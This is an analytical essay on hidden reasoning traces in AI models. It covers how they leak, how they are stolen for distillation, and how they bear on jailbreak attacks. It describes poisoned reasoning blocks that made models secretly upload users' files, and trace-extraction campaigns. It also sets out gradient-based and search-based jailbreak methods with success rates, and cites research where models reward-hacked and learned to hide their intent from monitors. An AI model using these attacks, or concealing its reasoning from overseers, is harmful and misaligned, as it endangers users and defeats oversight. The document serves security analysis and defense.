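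Portable blocks also let attackers put text into a model's reasoning. Encryption was supposed to keep forged reasoning out, but until the companies tied blocks to their origin, it only stopped attackers from editing a trace. They could still have a model write a malicious trace and then move the whole block into someone else's session. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol received a block from the older o4-mini. When the user asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, the model wrote one that also uploaded the file to the attacker's server. The instruction to upload it did not appear in the readable conversation.

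### Repairs and another leak

Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the companies before publishing, and by August 2026 their attacks no longer worked. The researchers had proposed several repairs. A provider can keep traces on its own servers and give the customer only a random reference number, which leaves no block to move but requires more storage. It can also compute each block's authentication code, which exposes tampering, from the customer's identity and the preceding conversation as well as the trace. The code then won't match if someone sends the block from a different account or after a different conversation. But legitimate software often edits conversations too, for example to shorten them, and this would also cause a mismatch.

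Others had been using the same weakness on a larger scale. On September 30, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI disclosed an operation to extract protected reasoning. The operators had moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and got a model to write it out. OpenAI stressed that they "did not break our encryption". According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1, about a month after Green's post. On July 24 and 25 it counted 16,000 matching requests from 4,000 users. By July 28, when it stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

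OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded. At the July peak, they averaged only four per user, so a limit on each account's requests would have done little to stop them. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but published no evidence for this.

The August repairs missed a second flaw at OpenAI, which researchers at the security company Xint found that month. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes it. OpenAI's API can condense a long conversation into an encrypted item called a compaction. The model that condenses the conversation can read the hidden trace, and the compaction still worked with other models. An attacker could therefore extract a trace through a compaction, even though the trace's own block no longer worked with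 other models. The leak occurred at every level of reasoning effort Xint tried. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 23 and paid a $6,000 reward.

Accounts of the August repairs differ. Panfilov and colleagues write that providers largely solved the problem by tightening their checks, for instance by making a block valid only in its original conversation and with its original model. According to Becker, OpenAI at first blocked only the use of a trace by a different model. Both accounts can be true if the companies chose different repairs, but Xint's result shows that OpenAI's first fix left another way to recover traces.

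Anthropic announced its own measures on October 12. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article, that customers who opened API accounts after August 31 can no longer edit the conversation history on two recent Anthropic models, and that older models can't read the traces of newer ones. Anthropic also added classifiers that wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Early evidence suggests that the new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). This figure measures the total volume collected, so it doesn't directly show how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

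### OpenAI's extraction tests

OpenAI published success rates for individual attacks on November 20, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Its tests distinguish a trace that the model wrote for an earlier request from one it writes for the current request. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) gives the averages:

| Trace the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
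|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the test in more detail. The attackers were six AI systems that adapted to the target's replies. They received only the information an outside customer would see, which is realistic for a thief.

The older model came out in September, after the August repairs, yet more than half of the attacks on earlier traces succeeded. The flaw that Xint found was still open at the time and may account for some of these successes. The newer model has several additional defenses. OpenAI ties each trace to the conversation before it and discards the trace if someone edits that conversation. It also used past successful attacks to train the model to refuse extraction attempts. Classifiers screen both the request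 and the output. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) notes that this output includes the text the model sends to outside tools.

Because the model and the safeguards changed together, the table can't show which defense mattered most. But extraction from earlier requests fell by a factor of 270, compared with about 25 for current requests, and went from the easier task to the harder one. One would expect this pattern if tying traces to their conversations accounted for much of the reduction, since an attacker can't move a trace to another conversation before the model has finished writing it.

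The low rates show only how often six particular attackers succeeded, and a better attacker might succeed more often. The tests of image classifiers had the same weakness. Training on past attacks helps most against similar attackers. OpenAI didn't report how often its defenses blocked legitimate requests. The defenses also create a problem for developers whose software shortens or rewrites a conversation, because the model loses the later reasoning and has to think again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse.

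Suppose each request independently has a 0.2% chance of success. Recovering one trace would then take 500 requests on average, compared with about two at the September rate. In the earlier example of a three-part prompt, an attacker needed about 300 tries with the traces and about 1,000,000 without them. At 500 requests per trace, those 300 tries would take about 150,000 requests, which is still fewer than 1,000,000. For a two-part prompt, the attacker would need about 100,000 requests with recovered traces and only 10,000 without them, so recovery would no longer help. In practice, the provider would probably close the attacker's accounts long before he reached any of these totals.

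### Why encryption cannot settle the matter

Encryption protects the trace while it is outside the provider's servers, but the model needs the trace as ordinary text to continue its work. In the two-stage description of a request, the answer y has probability p(y | x, r), so it depends on the trace r as well as the input x. In an extraction attack, which is a type of jailbreak, the attacker looks for an input x that makes the model include r in y. Stronger encryption does not make this harder. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted blocks can never be "more than semi-hidden" unless the model itself resists every such attack.

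Keeping the traces on the server does not remove this limit, because the model still reads them there. A provider could instead delete each trace once the model has answered, which Panfilov and colleagues say several providers support. An attacker could then extract no traces from earlier requests, but the model would lose reasoning it might need later. The current request's trace would remain exposed, because the model reads it while writing its answer.

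The provider has one advantage here that it lacks against other jailbreaks, because it holds the exact trace it wants to protect and can compare every answer with it. A classifier that looks for dangerous chemistry, by contrast, has to judge whether a text is harmful. A simple comparison catches a verbatim copy of the trace but can miss an altered one. A stricter comparison would block more legitimate answers, because a good answer shares much of its content with the reasoning behind it.

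A provider can therefore make extraction rare and difficult, but can't guarantee that it never happens without also guaranteeing that the model withstands every attack of this kind.

### Reconstructing a trace from what is visible

An attacker who cannot extract the trace can try to reconstruct it. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and collected its answers and reasoning summaries. A separate model, trained for the purpose, turned these into long, plausible traces. Zhang and colleagues then used the traces to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. That model scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone.

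A reconstruction can be useful for copying a model without being accurate, because a student model can learn from any sound route to the answer. Real traces are still more useful than summaries. 许 reports an Anthropic test in which a model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI found a similar advantage in two cybersecurity tests when it let the student models reason at length. On one of them, ExploitBench, the model trained on full traces scored 36.0% and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2%. When the models could reason much less, the one trained on summaries led by 18.0% to 13.6%, according to 日本時事新聞.

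Someone developing a jailbreak needs to know why the model refused one particular prompt, and a reconstruction cannot add to what he has already seen. Let R be the real trace for a given prompt, V everything visible about that request, and R̂ a reconstruction made from V. Then

I(R; R̂) ≤ I(R; V),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. For example, suppose that two attempts end in the same refusal, with the same summary and the same token count. In the first the model saw through the pretext, and in the second it believed the pretext but objected to the wording. The reconstructing model receives identical material both times, so it has no way to tell these cases apart. Any difference between its two reconstructions is chance. If the summary is wrong, as in the geometry problem, the reconstruction will probably repeat the error in more convincing detail.

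A reconstruction may still organize the visible clues better than the attacker could, and it can imitate how a model typically reasons. Kuo and colleagues' attack relied on such imitation, and it succeeded against o3-mini with text borrowed from another model. A reconstructed trace might therefore work nearly as well as a real one in an attack like theirs. Zhang and colleagues' result concerns mathematics and does not rule this out.

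## Is hiding the trace a real defense or security through obscurity?

Hiding a reasoning trace protects its text and slows some attackers. It becomes security through obscurity when a company or tester relies on attackers never learning how the model reasons. Kerckhoffs' principle, which the 2019 testing guide for image defenses followed, limits which secrets a system's security may depend on, and a trace only partly meets its conditions for an acceptable secret.

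### What Kerckhoffs allowed

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, stated the rule in 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article on military ciphers. The second of his six requirements is that the system must not need secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. The system meant the code tables, dictionaries and machines, which many people had to carry and the enemy could capture in any battle. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

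Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, generalizes the second and third requirements into the rule that designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace, because any secret is a point at which a system can break. The principle requires designers to build a system as though the enemy already had its design, but it doesn't require them to publish that design. A provider can therefore hide its traces and still respect the principle, as long as its model would be acceptably safe if the traces were visible.

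Kerckhoffs also answered an argument that resembles one for hiding traces. Some experts thought a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because wartime orders soon lose their value and an army could always change its key. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who broke one message could immediately read every other message in the same key. He considered it essential that an army could change its key, but warned against counting on this during a long campaign.

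Like a cracked cryptographic key, a jailbreak may take weeks to find, but anyone can then use it immediately until the provider fixes the weakness.

### Is a trace like a key?

A trace is in one way a better secret than a key, because the model writes a new trace for every request. An attacker who obtains one trace can't use it to read the next. For a similar reason, the 2019 testing guide by Carlini and colleagues allows an image defense to keep its fresh random numbers secret, but only if their distribution is public.

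Hiding traces also keeps their distribution secret, and that distribution lasts as long as the model does. An attacker who collects enough traces can learn the model's habits, such as what it checks first and which excuses it tends to accept. Suppose a model begins 30% of its traces by considering the user's stated purpose. With a hundred traces, an attacker could estimate that rate to within about nine percentage points, at 95% confidence. If a provider stopped 99% of attempts to collect traces, 10,000 attempts would still yield a hundred.

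A model's reasoning habits can carry over to later models. The reasoning that Kuo and colleagues took from o1 also worked against o3-mini. In Kerckhoffs' terms, these habits are more like the code tables than the key, because a provider can replace a key quickly but has to retrain a model to change how it reasons.

The system encrypts the reasoning blocks with proper keys, which are small and replaceable, but the extractions of 2026 worked without breaking the encryption. A passcode that appears in a trace is also a legitimate secret, because its owner can change it after a leak.

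### Hidden traces and obfuscated gradients compared

| | Obfuscated gradients | Hidden traces |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker loses | The direction in which to change the image | Text that may explain why an attempt failed |
| What remains | Adversarial images within the allowed limit | Prompts and injections that succeed |
| How reliable the lost signal was | Accurate for very small changes, in an ordinary network | Often misleading about what decided the answer |
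| What the attacker can use instead | Smooth substitutes, averages, the model's scores | Refusals, summaries, token counts, practice on other models |
| Where the attacker works | On his own copy of the model | On the provider's servers, through an account |
| What the defenders claimed | Robustness against attackers with full access | No measured protection against jailbreaks |

The main lesson of 2018 is that an attacker's failure to find a successful input is weak evidence that none exists. This holds whether the attacker lacked access to gradients or to the reasoning trace.

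The advice to assume a well-informed attacker also applies here. Athalye and colleagues hold that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the system and know its architecture and training algorithm, although the weights may stay secret. The large API providers publish little about their architectures or training algorithms, so a provider that followed this advice would have to assume that attackers know more than it has told them.

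The verdict on the image defenses does not carry over to hidden traces, because it concerned defenses that claimed robustness against white-box attackers and failed under their designers' own conditions. Athalye and colleagues excluded from their study a paper that claimed only black-box security. They also acknowledged that one broken defense, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it rebuilt the image.

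An API provider can make a similarly narrow claim, for example that outsiders who see only answers and send at most 1,000 requests succeed on fewer than 2% of harmful goals. Someone who breaks the model using stolen weights has not refuted that claim, but has shown that the model is vulnerable to attacks the claim doesn't cover.

Athalye and colleagues' rule against artificial limits on an attacker's computing power also needs changing. The rule is reasonable when the attacker can run the model on his own machine for as long as he likes, but an API provider imposes real limits because it charges for requests and can close accounts. The extra queries that an attacker needs without the trace therefore count as protection, provided that anyone claiming this protection states how many queries the attacker gets.

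OpenAI and Anthropic have published no claim that a low attack success rate, measured without traces, proves the model itself is robust. The charge of security through obscurity is therefore fairer against people who do make that claim.

### How delay can protect a model

Hiding traces is most useful when the provider also monitors its accounts, because every additional request that attackers have to send gives the provider another chance to detect them. Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February 2026 through IP addresses and request metadata. In one of them, it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. Johnson reports that after OpenAI's own case in July, the company banned accounts, tightened its signup controls and expanded its network monitoring.

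The three-part prompt from the search-cost example shows how the two measures can reinforce each other. Suppose that each request carries a probability d = 0.1% of a ban. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of success before a ban is about

p / (p + d).

If the trace shows which parts passed, the attacker can search for one part at a time, so p = 1%. His chance of finding each part is about 91%, and his chance of finding all three is 0.91³, or about 75%. Without the trace, he has to find all three at once, so p is one in a million and his chance is about 0.1%. Real traces are less reliable than this, so hiding them would help less.

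Delay is also more valuable if the provider repairs weaknesses. Suppose that attackers take T days to find a jailbreak, the provider takes D days to notice and repair it, and the search then starts again. The share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is

D / (T + D).

If T is 30 days and D is 10, the share is 25%. If hiding the trace triples T to 90 days, the share falls to 10%.

### When the trace itself needs protection

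A trace can also contain information an attacker wants. OpenAI warns that extracting a model's reasoning "can reveal information withheld from the final answer". Hiding the trace is then ordinary access control, because an attacker may know everything about the system's design and still be unable to read the trace, unless he can make the model repeat it.

Panfilov and colleagues criticize encrypted traces but see an advantage in them. A model can consider harmful information while it reasons without passing it on to the user.

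### Leaving the trace untrained

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a language model to read the traces of other models, such as o3-mini, during coding tasks. The monitor looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Reading the traces could work far better than watching only actions and outputs, and even GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, could detect reward hacking this way.

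Monitoring reasoning traces for misbehavior depends on developers not training the traces to look harmless. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalized models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehavior continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

This strengthens OpenAI's original argument for hiding traces. If users can read the harmful or embarrassing parts of a raw trace, the company has a reason to train the model not to produce them, and the model may learn to conceal its intentions from the company's own monitors. Hiding the traces from users lets the company leave them as they are.

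The weakest step is assuming that the company would give in to the pressure, since Anthropic did not do so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, hiding the trace probably makes the policy easier to maintain, though it also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the company is following it.

A trace that reveals enough to be useful to a monitor may also be useful to an attacker. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' limited control over their traces as reassuring for safety. The same limitation would help an attacker who could read the traces, because the model could not easily keep its weaknesses out of them. A developer that leaves its traces untrained therefore has more reason to hide them than one that trains them for public display.

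### When the protection runs out

Bans do little against an attacker with many accounts. In the example above, an attacker without the trace needs about a million tries. If each request carries a 0.1% risk of a ban, he would lose about 1,000 accounts. According to Just Security, a single proxy network used for copying Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones to make the pattern harder to see. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

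eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes similar persistence. The US agencies documented attempts to extract reasoning traces and to switch access routes automatically after a block. The operators also tried to find out whether providers had changed their models' behavior to frustrate them. These campaigns aimed to copy models, but someone searching for a jailbreak could use the same accounts and proxies.

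An attacker who has a model's weights can run it without an account and read every trace, and nobody counts his requests. If someone steals the weights, hiding the traces permanently stops working as a protection against him, because the provider cannot recall the copy. A company that serves an open-weight model gains almost no protection by hiding the traces from its users, because an attacker can download the same model and read its traces while developing a jailbreak.

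Secrecy can also make people overconfident. Kerckhoffs tells of an enciphered dispatch that reached the French war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked his son, an officer, to try reading it without the key, and the son succeeded within a few hours. Kerckhoffs was amazed that respected teachers recommended ciphers that a reasonably experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He blamed this partly on a lack of serious work on codebreaking.

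A low attack success rate can be misleading in the same way if the testers never saw the traces, because the test measured the combined effect of the model and the secrecy. The company may rely on that rate when deciding whether to release the weights, or keep relying on it after traces have leaked, as happened in 2026. In either case, attackers would face the model without the secrecy.

### One layer among several

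OpenAI does not present hidden traces as a complete defense. Its November account of adversarial distillation describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI likewise combines safety training, testing, code review and trace monitoring to manage how its agents behave. Engineers call this approach defense in depth, and secrecy can be part of it.

Another layer of defense adds less protection when the attacks that defeat the other layers also defeat it. Two layers that each stop 90% of attacks let 1% through if they fail independently, but 10% if they fail against the same attacks, in which case the second layer adds nothing. Hidden traces and a model's refusals probably share some weaknesses, because extracting a trace is a kind of jailbreak. An attacker who is good at persuading a model to break its rules may get both the forbidden answer and a trace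 that helps improve the next attempt.

A provider can use Kerckhoffs' principle to decide how much to rely on hiding traces, by asking whether its other defenses would still be adequate if every trace became readable. If they would, hiding the traces adds some safety with little risk of false confidence.

### What users and outside researchers lose

Customers pay for reasoning they can't read. O'Shei objects that they need it to follow what an agent is doing in a complex task. He concedes that traces are not always reliable, but says they are often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. Seeing that sign early can allow customers to stop a destructive action before it does damage.

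OpenAI answers that exact traces can transfer dangerous skills, especially in offensive cybersecurity, to models outside its control. Both positions depend on traces being informative, and they differ over who should have the information. Summaries are a compromise, but customers need accurate ones to catch a misbehaving agent, and Panfilov and colleagues found that a considerable number were inaccurate.

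Hidden text can also work against the user, as in the test with the presentation script. In a longer experiment, Panfilov and colleagues inserted a poisoned block near the end of a record of automated research. When they continued the task as an unsuspecting user might, Claude Opus 4.7 uploaded a file about its research methods to the attacker's server after every update.

Hidden traces can also contain private data. Of the 6,708 published sessions that the researchers decoded, 328 (4.9%) had at least one real sensitive item in the hidden reasoning. Among these, the sessions from genuine users contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords. This happened repeatedly when the model was asked to clean up a session, because it listed in its trace the secrets it had to remove. The only way for users to share a log safely is to delete the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues argue that providers should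 at least tell users when a hidden trace contains personal information.

If the provider kept every trace on its own servers, users could not accidentally publish a block and attackers could not poison one. But users would still be unable to see how the model had used their data.

Hiding traces deprives outside researchers of evidence about the models that most people use. In their online account of the work, Panfilov and colleagues write that when traces briefly became readable, researchers could compare long-standing ideas about hidden reasoning with real examples. These included passages in which models reasoned about their own alignment or about the system grading them. Researchers studying commercial models normally have little such material.

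From a safety perspective alone, Panfilov and colleagues would prefer users to have the full traces, so that people outside the companies could also watch for problems. They suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a competitor gains less from copying an old model. It still poses some risk to newer models, because an old model's reasoning can help someone attack its successor.

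Hiding the trace from researchers can also weaken security. Outsiders found and reported the flaws in the encrypted blocks, and they might find other weaknesses sooner if they could read the traces. In the earlier calculation, hiding the trace tripled the time attackers needed to find a jailbreak, from 30 days to 90, and cut the share of time with a working jailbreak from 25% to 10%. If it also tripled the time before someone reported the jailbreak and the provider repaired it, from 10 days to 30, the share would return to 25%.

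## Why can an attack with full access to the weights still mislead?

A tester who has a model's weights can read every trace and compute gradients, but he can still mistake a vulnerable model for a robust one. This can happen because a reasoning model makes a long series of random choices between the prompt and the answer, and gradients do not pass through such choices in the usual way.

### The sum over traces

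By the earlier formula for s(x), the probability of a bad answer y to the prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r),

with one term for every trace r.

Suppose that on one prompt the model writes only two traces. It writes a safe trace 90% of the time and then gives a bad answer 1% of the time. It writes an unsafe trace 10% of the time and then gives a bad answer 80% of the time. The true rate of bad answers is

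0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089, or 8.9%.

A tester who samples one trace and measures how often a bad answer follows it will get 1% nine times out of ten. He needs to sample 29 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing the unsafe trace. If he makes the model choose its most likely token at every step, as many tests do, he may see only the safe trace, however often he repeats the test. An attacker who sends the same prompt 50 times with the model's normal randomness has a 99% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

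Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured this gap on models that do not reason before they answer. One of their attacks was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard gradient attack on text. It adds a short string to the prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, and keeps the best replacement it tries. GCG succeeded on 20% of harmful requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B when judged by one answer per request. When the researchers drew 50 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if at least one was harmful, the rates rose to 87% and 79%, which reversed the order of the two models' apparent robustness.

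### Where the gradient gets lost

To make a bad answer more likely, an attacker wants the gradient of P(y | x) with respect to the prompt. By the product rule, this is

∇P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · ∇P(y | x, r) + Σᵣ P(y | x, r) · ∇P(r | x).

The first sum measures how the prompt affects the answer when the trace stays the same, and the second measures how the prompt affects which trace the model writes.

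This gradient exists, but it is hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible traces of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can add up all the terms. In a single run, the model draws one token at a time, and a tiny change to the prompt usually leaves each draw unchanged. An attacker who records the trace and differentiates only the answer computes the first sum but omits the second.

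In the example, suppose that a change of wording makes the unsafe trace appear 20% of the time instead of 10%, but doesn't change what follows either trace. The rate of bad answers rises from 8.9% to 16.8%. An attacker who holds the trace fixed finds no effect and discards the change, even though it would have nearly doubled the rate of bad answers.

All three causes that Athalye and colleagues found in image defenses have a counterpart here. Choosing a token is a discrete step, like rounding a pixel value, so it shatters the gradient. The choice is also random. If the attacker replaces the discrete steps with smooth approximations, the gradient has to pass back through thousands of repeated steps, where it can vanish or explode. These problems come from the way reasoning models generate text, so they arise even if nobody adds them as a defense.

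### Averaging over many traces

Against randomized image defenses, attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. That worked because the distribution of the draws did not depend on the image. The distribution of traces does depend on the prompt, so an average of ordinary gradients still leaves out the second sum. An identity used in reinforcement learning, where the method is called REINFORCE, brings it back:

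∇P(r | x) = P(r | x) · ∇log P(r | x).

The attacker can now sample traces, multiply each trace's ∇log P(r | x) by the probability that a bad answer follows it, and average the results.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Let q be the unsafe trace's share in the example, currently 0.1. The true slope of the bad-answer rate with respect to q is 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79. If the attacker samples the unsafe trace, his estimate is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, about ten times the true value. Nine times out of ten he samples the safe trace instead, and his estimate is −0.01 / 0.9, or about −0.01, which has the wrong sign. He needs about 900 traces to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the true value. If only one trace in 10,000 were unsafe, a sample of 900 would usually include none.

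Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, used this approach on models that do not reason first. Earlier attacks had tried to make the model begin with a fixed phrase agreeing to the request. In one such attack, Gemma 1.1 7B was more than 60% likely to begin that way, but it then completed the answer harmlessly. Geisler and colleagues instead sampled several responses yᵢ, had another model score the harmfulness hᵢ of each, and followed

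Σᵢ (hᵢ − bᵢ) · ∇log P(yᵢ | x),

where bᵢ is the average score of the other responses. This moves the search toward responses that are more harmful than the rest and away from those that are less so.

On 200 requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 73%. Against a version protected by "circuit breakers", a form of safety training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content, it rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% on the requests where the researchers could start from a harmful response already obtained from the unprotected model.

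The attack depended on finding rare successes and keeping them. Adding one random response to the fixed phrase raised the share of requests on which the attack succeeded only from 35% to 36%. Also keeping harmful responses found during the attack raised it to 56%, and including the model's most likely response raised it to 73%. Geisler and colleagues used at most four responses per step and cut each to 128 tokens. A reasoning trace can be many times that length, so each step would take far more compute on a reasoning model.

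### Aiming at one trace

An attacker can avoid the sampling by choosing one trace r* and trying to make it, and the bad answer after it, more likely. Since no term in the sum is negative,

P(y | x) ≥ P(r* | x) · P(y | x, r*).

The right-hand side is a product of ordinary token probabilities, which the attacker can differentiate. Making it large shows that the model is vulnerable, but an attacker who fails to do so has learned about only one of an enormous number of possible traces.

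The bound can also be far too low. A trace of 1,000 tokens, each 99% likely, has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A model could give the bad answer almost every time but rarely write that exact trace.

The closest counterpart in image research is backward pass differentiable approximation, which worked because the substitute closely matched the step it replaced. But one trace may be a poor substitute for all the others. Geisler and colleagues similarly treat a fixed phrase as a biased version of their own method that samples only one response.

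### Searching without gradients

The remaining option is to change the prompt, run the model, and keep the changes that work, as in black-box attacks on images. This method can be used even when the model's computation includes random or discrete steps. The attacker can train a second language model by reinforcement learning to propose prompts, or generate them with a genetic algorithm.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) generally recommend gradient-free methods because they found gradient attacks on text "still unreliable", even against models that don't reason before answering. Small changes in wording can alter a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways. The team attacked 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero. Two defenses that rely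 on careful prompting let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but more than 95% of those found by an adaptive search. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) also uses a gradient-free method, and reports 56% success against o1-preview, a model with hidden traces, using attacks transferred from other models.

Choosing candidates by the right measure can matter more than having a gradient. In one experiment by Geisler and colleagues, an attack that changed tokens at random but selected candidates by the harmfulness of sampled responses beat standard GCG by a large margin.

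Search learns little while nearly every attempt fails, which is the problem that the one-bit attack on classifiers had to solve.

These results also complicate one of the 2018 warning signs, which is a black-box attack beating a white-box one. On text, this happens even with models that do not reason. It still shows that the gradient attack is weak, but reasoning is not necessarily the cause.

### The soft-token attack on o1

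Zaremba and colleagues ran a white-box attack on OpenAI's o1 models, giving the attacker more power than any customer has. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. In the arithmetic tasks, the attacker could set these numbers directly for the tagged text that the model was supposed to ignore. The resulting embedding, called a soft token, doesn't have to correspond to any word, so the attacker can adjust it smoothly by gradient descent.

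The researchers first sampled traces from the model on a set of training problems, at different levels of reasoning. They then looked for soft tokens z that maximized

log P(r | x, z) + log P(ỹ | x, z, r)

across those problems, where r is the sampled trace and ỹ is the wrong answer the attacker wanted. This is a form of aiming at fixed traces. They measured success on other problems, for which the model wrote new traces.

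In one example of the behavior the attack produces, a model had to find the smallest positive integer b for which x² + bx + 2008 factors into two binomials with integer coefficients. With a single soft token in the prompt, the model correctly worked out that b was 259, wrote a reminder to ignore the tagged text, and then answered 42.

Without a limit, the norm, or magnitude, of the soft tokens grew to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary embeddings. Zaremba and colleagues therefore also tested a version that scaled the tokens back to the average norm of an ordinary embedding every few steps. They varied the number of optimization steps and the number of soft tokens as measures of the attacker's effort.

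When the norm of the soft tokens was unlimited, adding more of them soon brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. With just one soft token, more reasoning helped the model on nearly all tasks. The model struggled most when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. The results with a norm limit are for multiplication problems where the attacker wanted the correct answer plus one. More reasoning again lowered the success rate, but enough soft tokens remained quite effective at every level of reasoning the researchers tested.

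### Does this rule out obstructed gradients?

Attacks using unlimited soft tokens almost always succeeded, which shows that the gradients carried useful information. This result also satisfies the 2018 check that an attack without a distortion limit should always succeed.

Weaker versions of the attack did worse as the model reasoned more. Longer reasoning may have made the model more robust, or it may have made the attacker's optimization harder. A longer trace adds terms to the objective, so the few tokens of the wrong answer make up a smaller part of it. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that the norm limit made optimization more difficult, and they were less confident that the norm-limited attack was as strong as it could be. Training was somewhat unstable with two norm-limited tokens.

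A further problem is that the researchers took the target traces from the model's own work on the problems, so the attack mostly tried to make the model reason as usual and then contradict itself. In the two-trace example, this is like trying to raise the 1% chance of a bad answer after the safe trace while ignoring the unsafe one. A trace whose reasoning led to the wrong answer might have held up better over long reasoning, but the attack did not search for one.

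Zaremba and colleagues suggest that soft tokens might give an upper bound on an attacker's success, since they are more powerful than text. The best possible soft tokens would give such a bound, but those an optimizer finds may do worse than the best text. The experiment is good evidence that o1's gradients were usable, but it does not show whether they became less usable as the traces got longer.

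### Attacks on open-weight reasoning models

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to reason about whether a request was harmful. In their method, TARS, the model first briefly imitated traces from DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning then rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For comparison, they trained another version by imitation alone.

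They attacked both models on HarmBench with GCG and with PAIR, a black-box attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after reading the target's final answers. They aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning, so that the model would begin a harmful answer in place of its trace. They considered it infeasible to aim GCG at the final answer, because the search would have had to pass through traces that sometimes exceed 1,000 tokens.

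| Model | Attack | Responses in which the reasoning ended properly | Share of those with a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARS | GCG | 68.7% | 92.8% |
| TARS | PAIR | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Imitation only | GCG | 91.9% | 82.7% |
| Imitation only | PAIR | 94.8% | 73.0% |

GCG often disrupted the TARS model's reasoning without getting a harmful answer. Of the responses in which the reasoning never ended properly, 83.8% were safe. The attack succeeded about 10% of the time with these responses included.

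That figure probably understates what an attacker could get. In some responses, the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning and then a safe one after it. Kim and colleagues scored only the text after the reasoning, so these responses counted as successful defenses, even though anyone running their own copy of the model could read the harmful part. The imitation-only model also shows the 2018 warning sign, since PAIR, which uses no gradients, did more damage than GCG. Kim and colleagues note that the attack could be strengthened by more computation or a better target, such as the beginning of a trace that leads to a harmful answer.

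"Infeasible" may also be too strong for a model this small. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG normally takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, for a total of 256,000. If each candidate needed a trace of 1,000 tokens, the model would generate 256 million tokens per request. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, that is about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than three times what *Claudini* allowed for a single attack in 2026. However, one trace per candidate would give a very noisy score, and averaging over 30 traces would take 30 times as much computation.

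In the *Claudini* experiments, AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, wrote and tested new attack algorithms. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that judges whether a message violates a written safety policy. The agents tried to make it skip its reasoning and classify a harmful request as safe. The final test used 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The best of 33 existing methods succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the agents' best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

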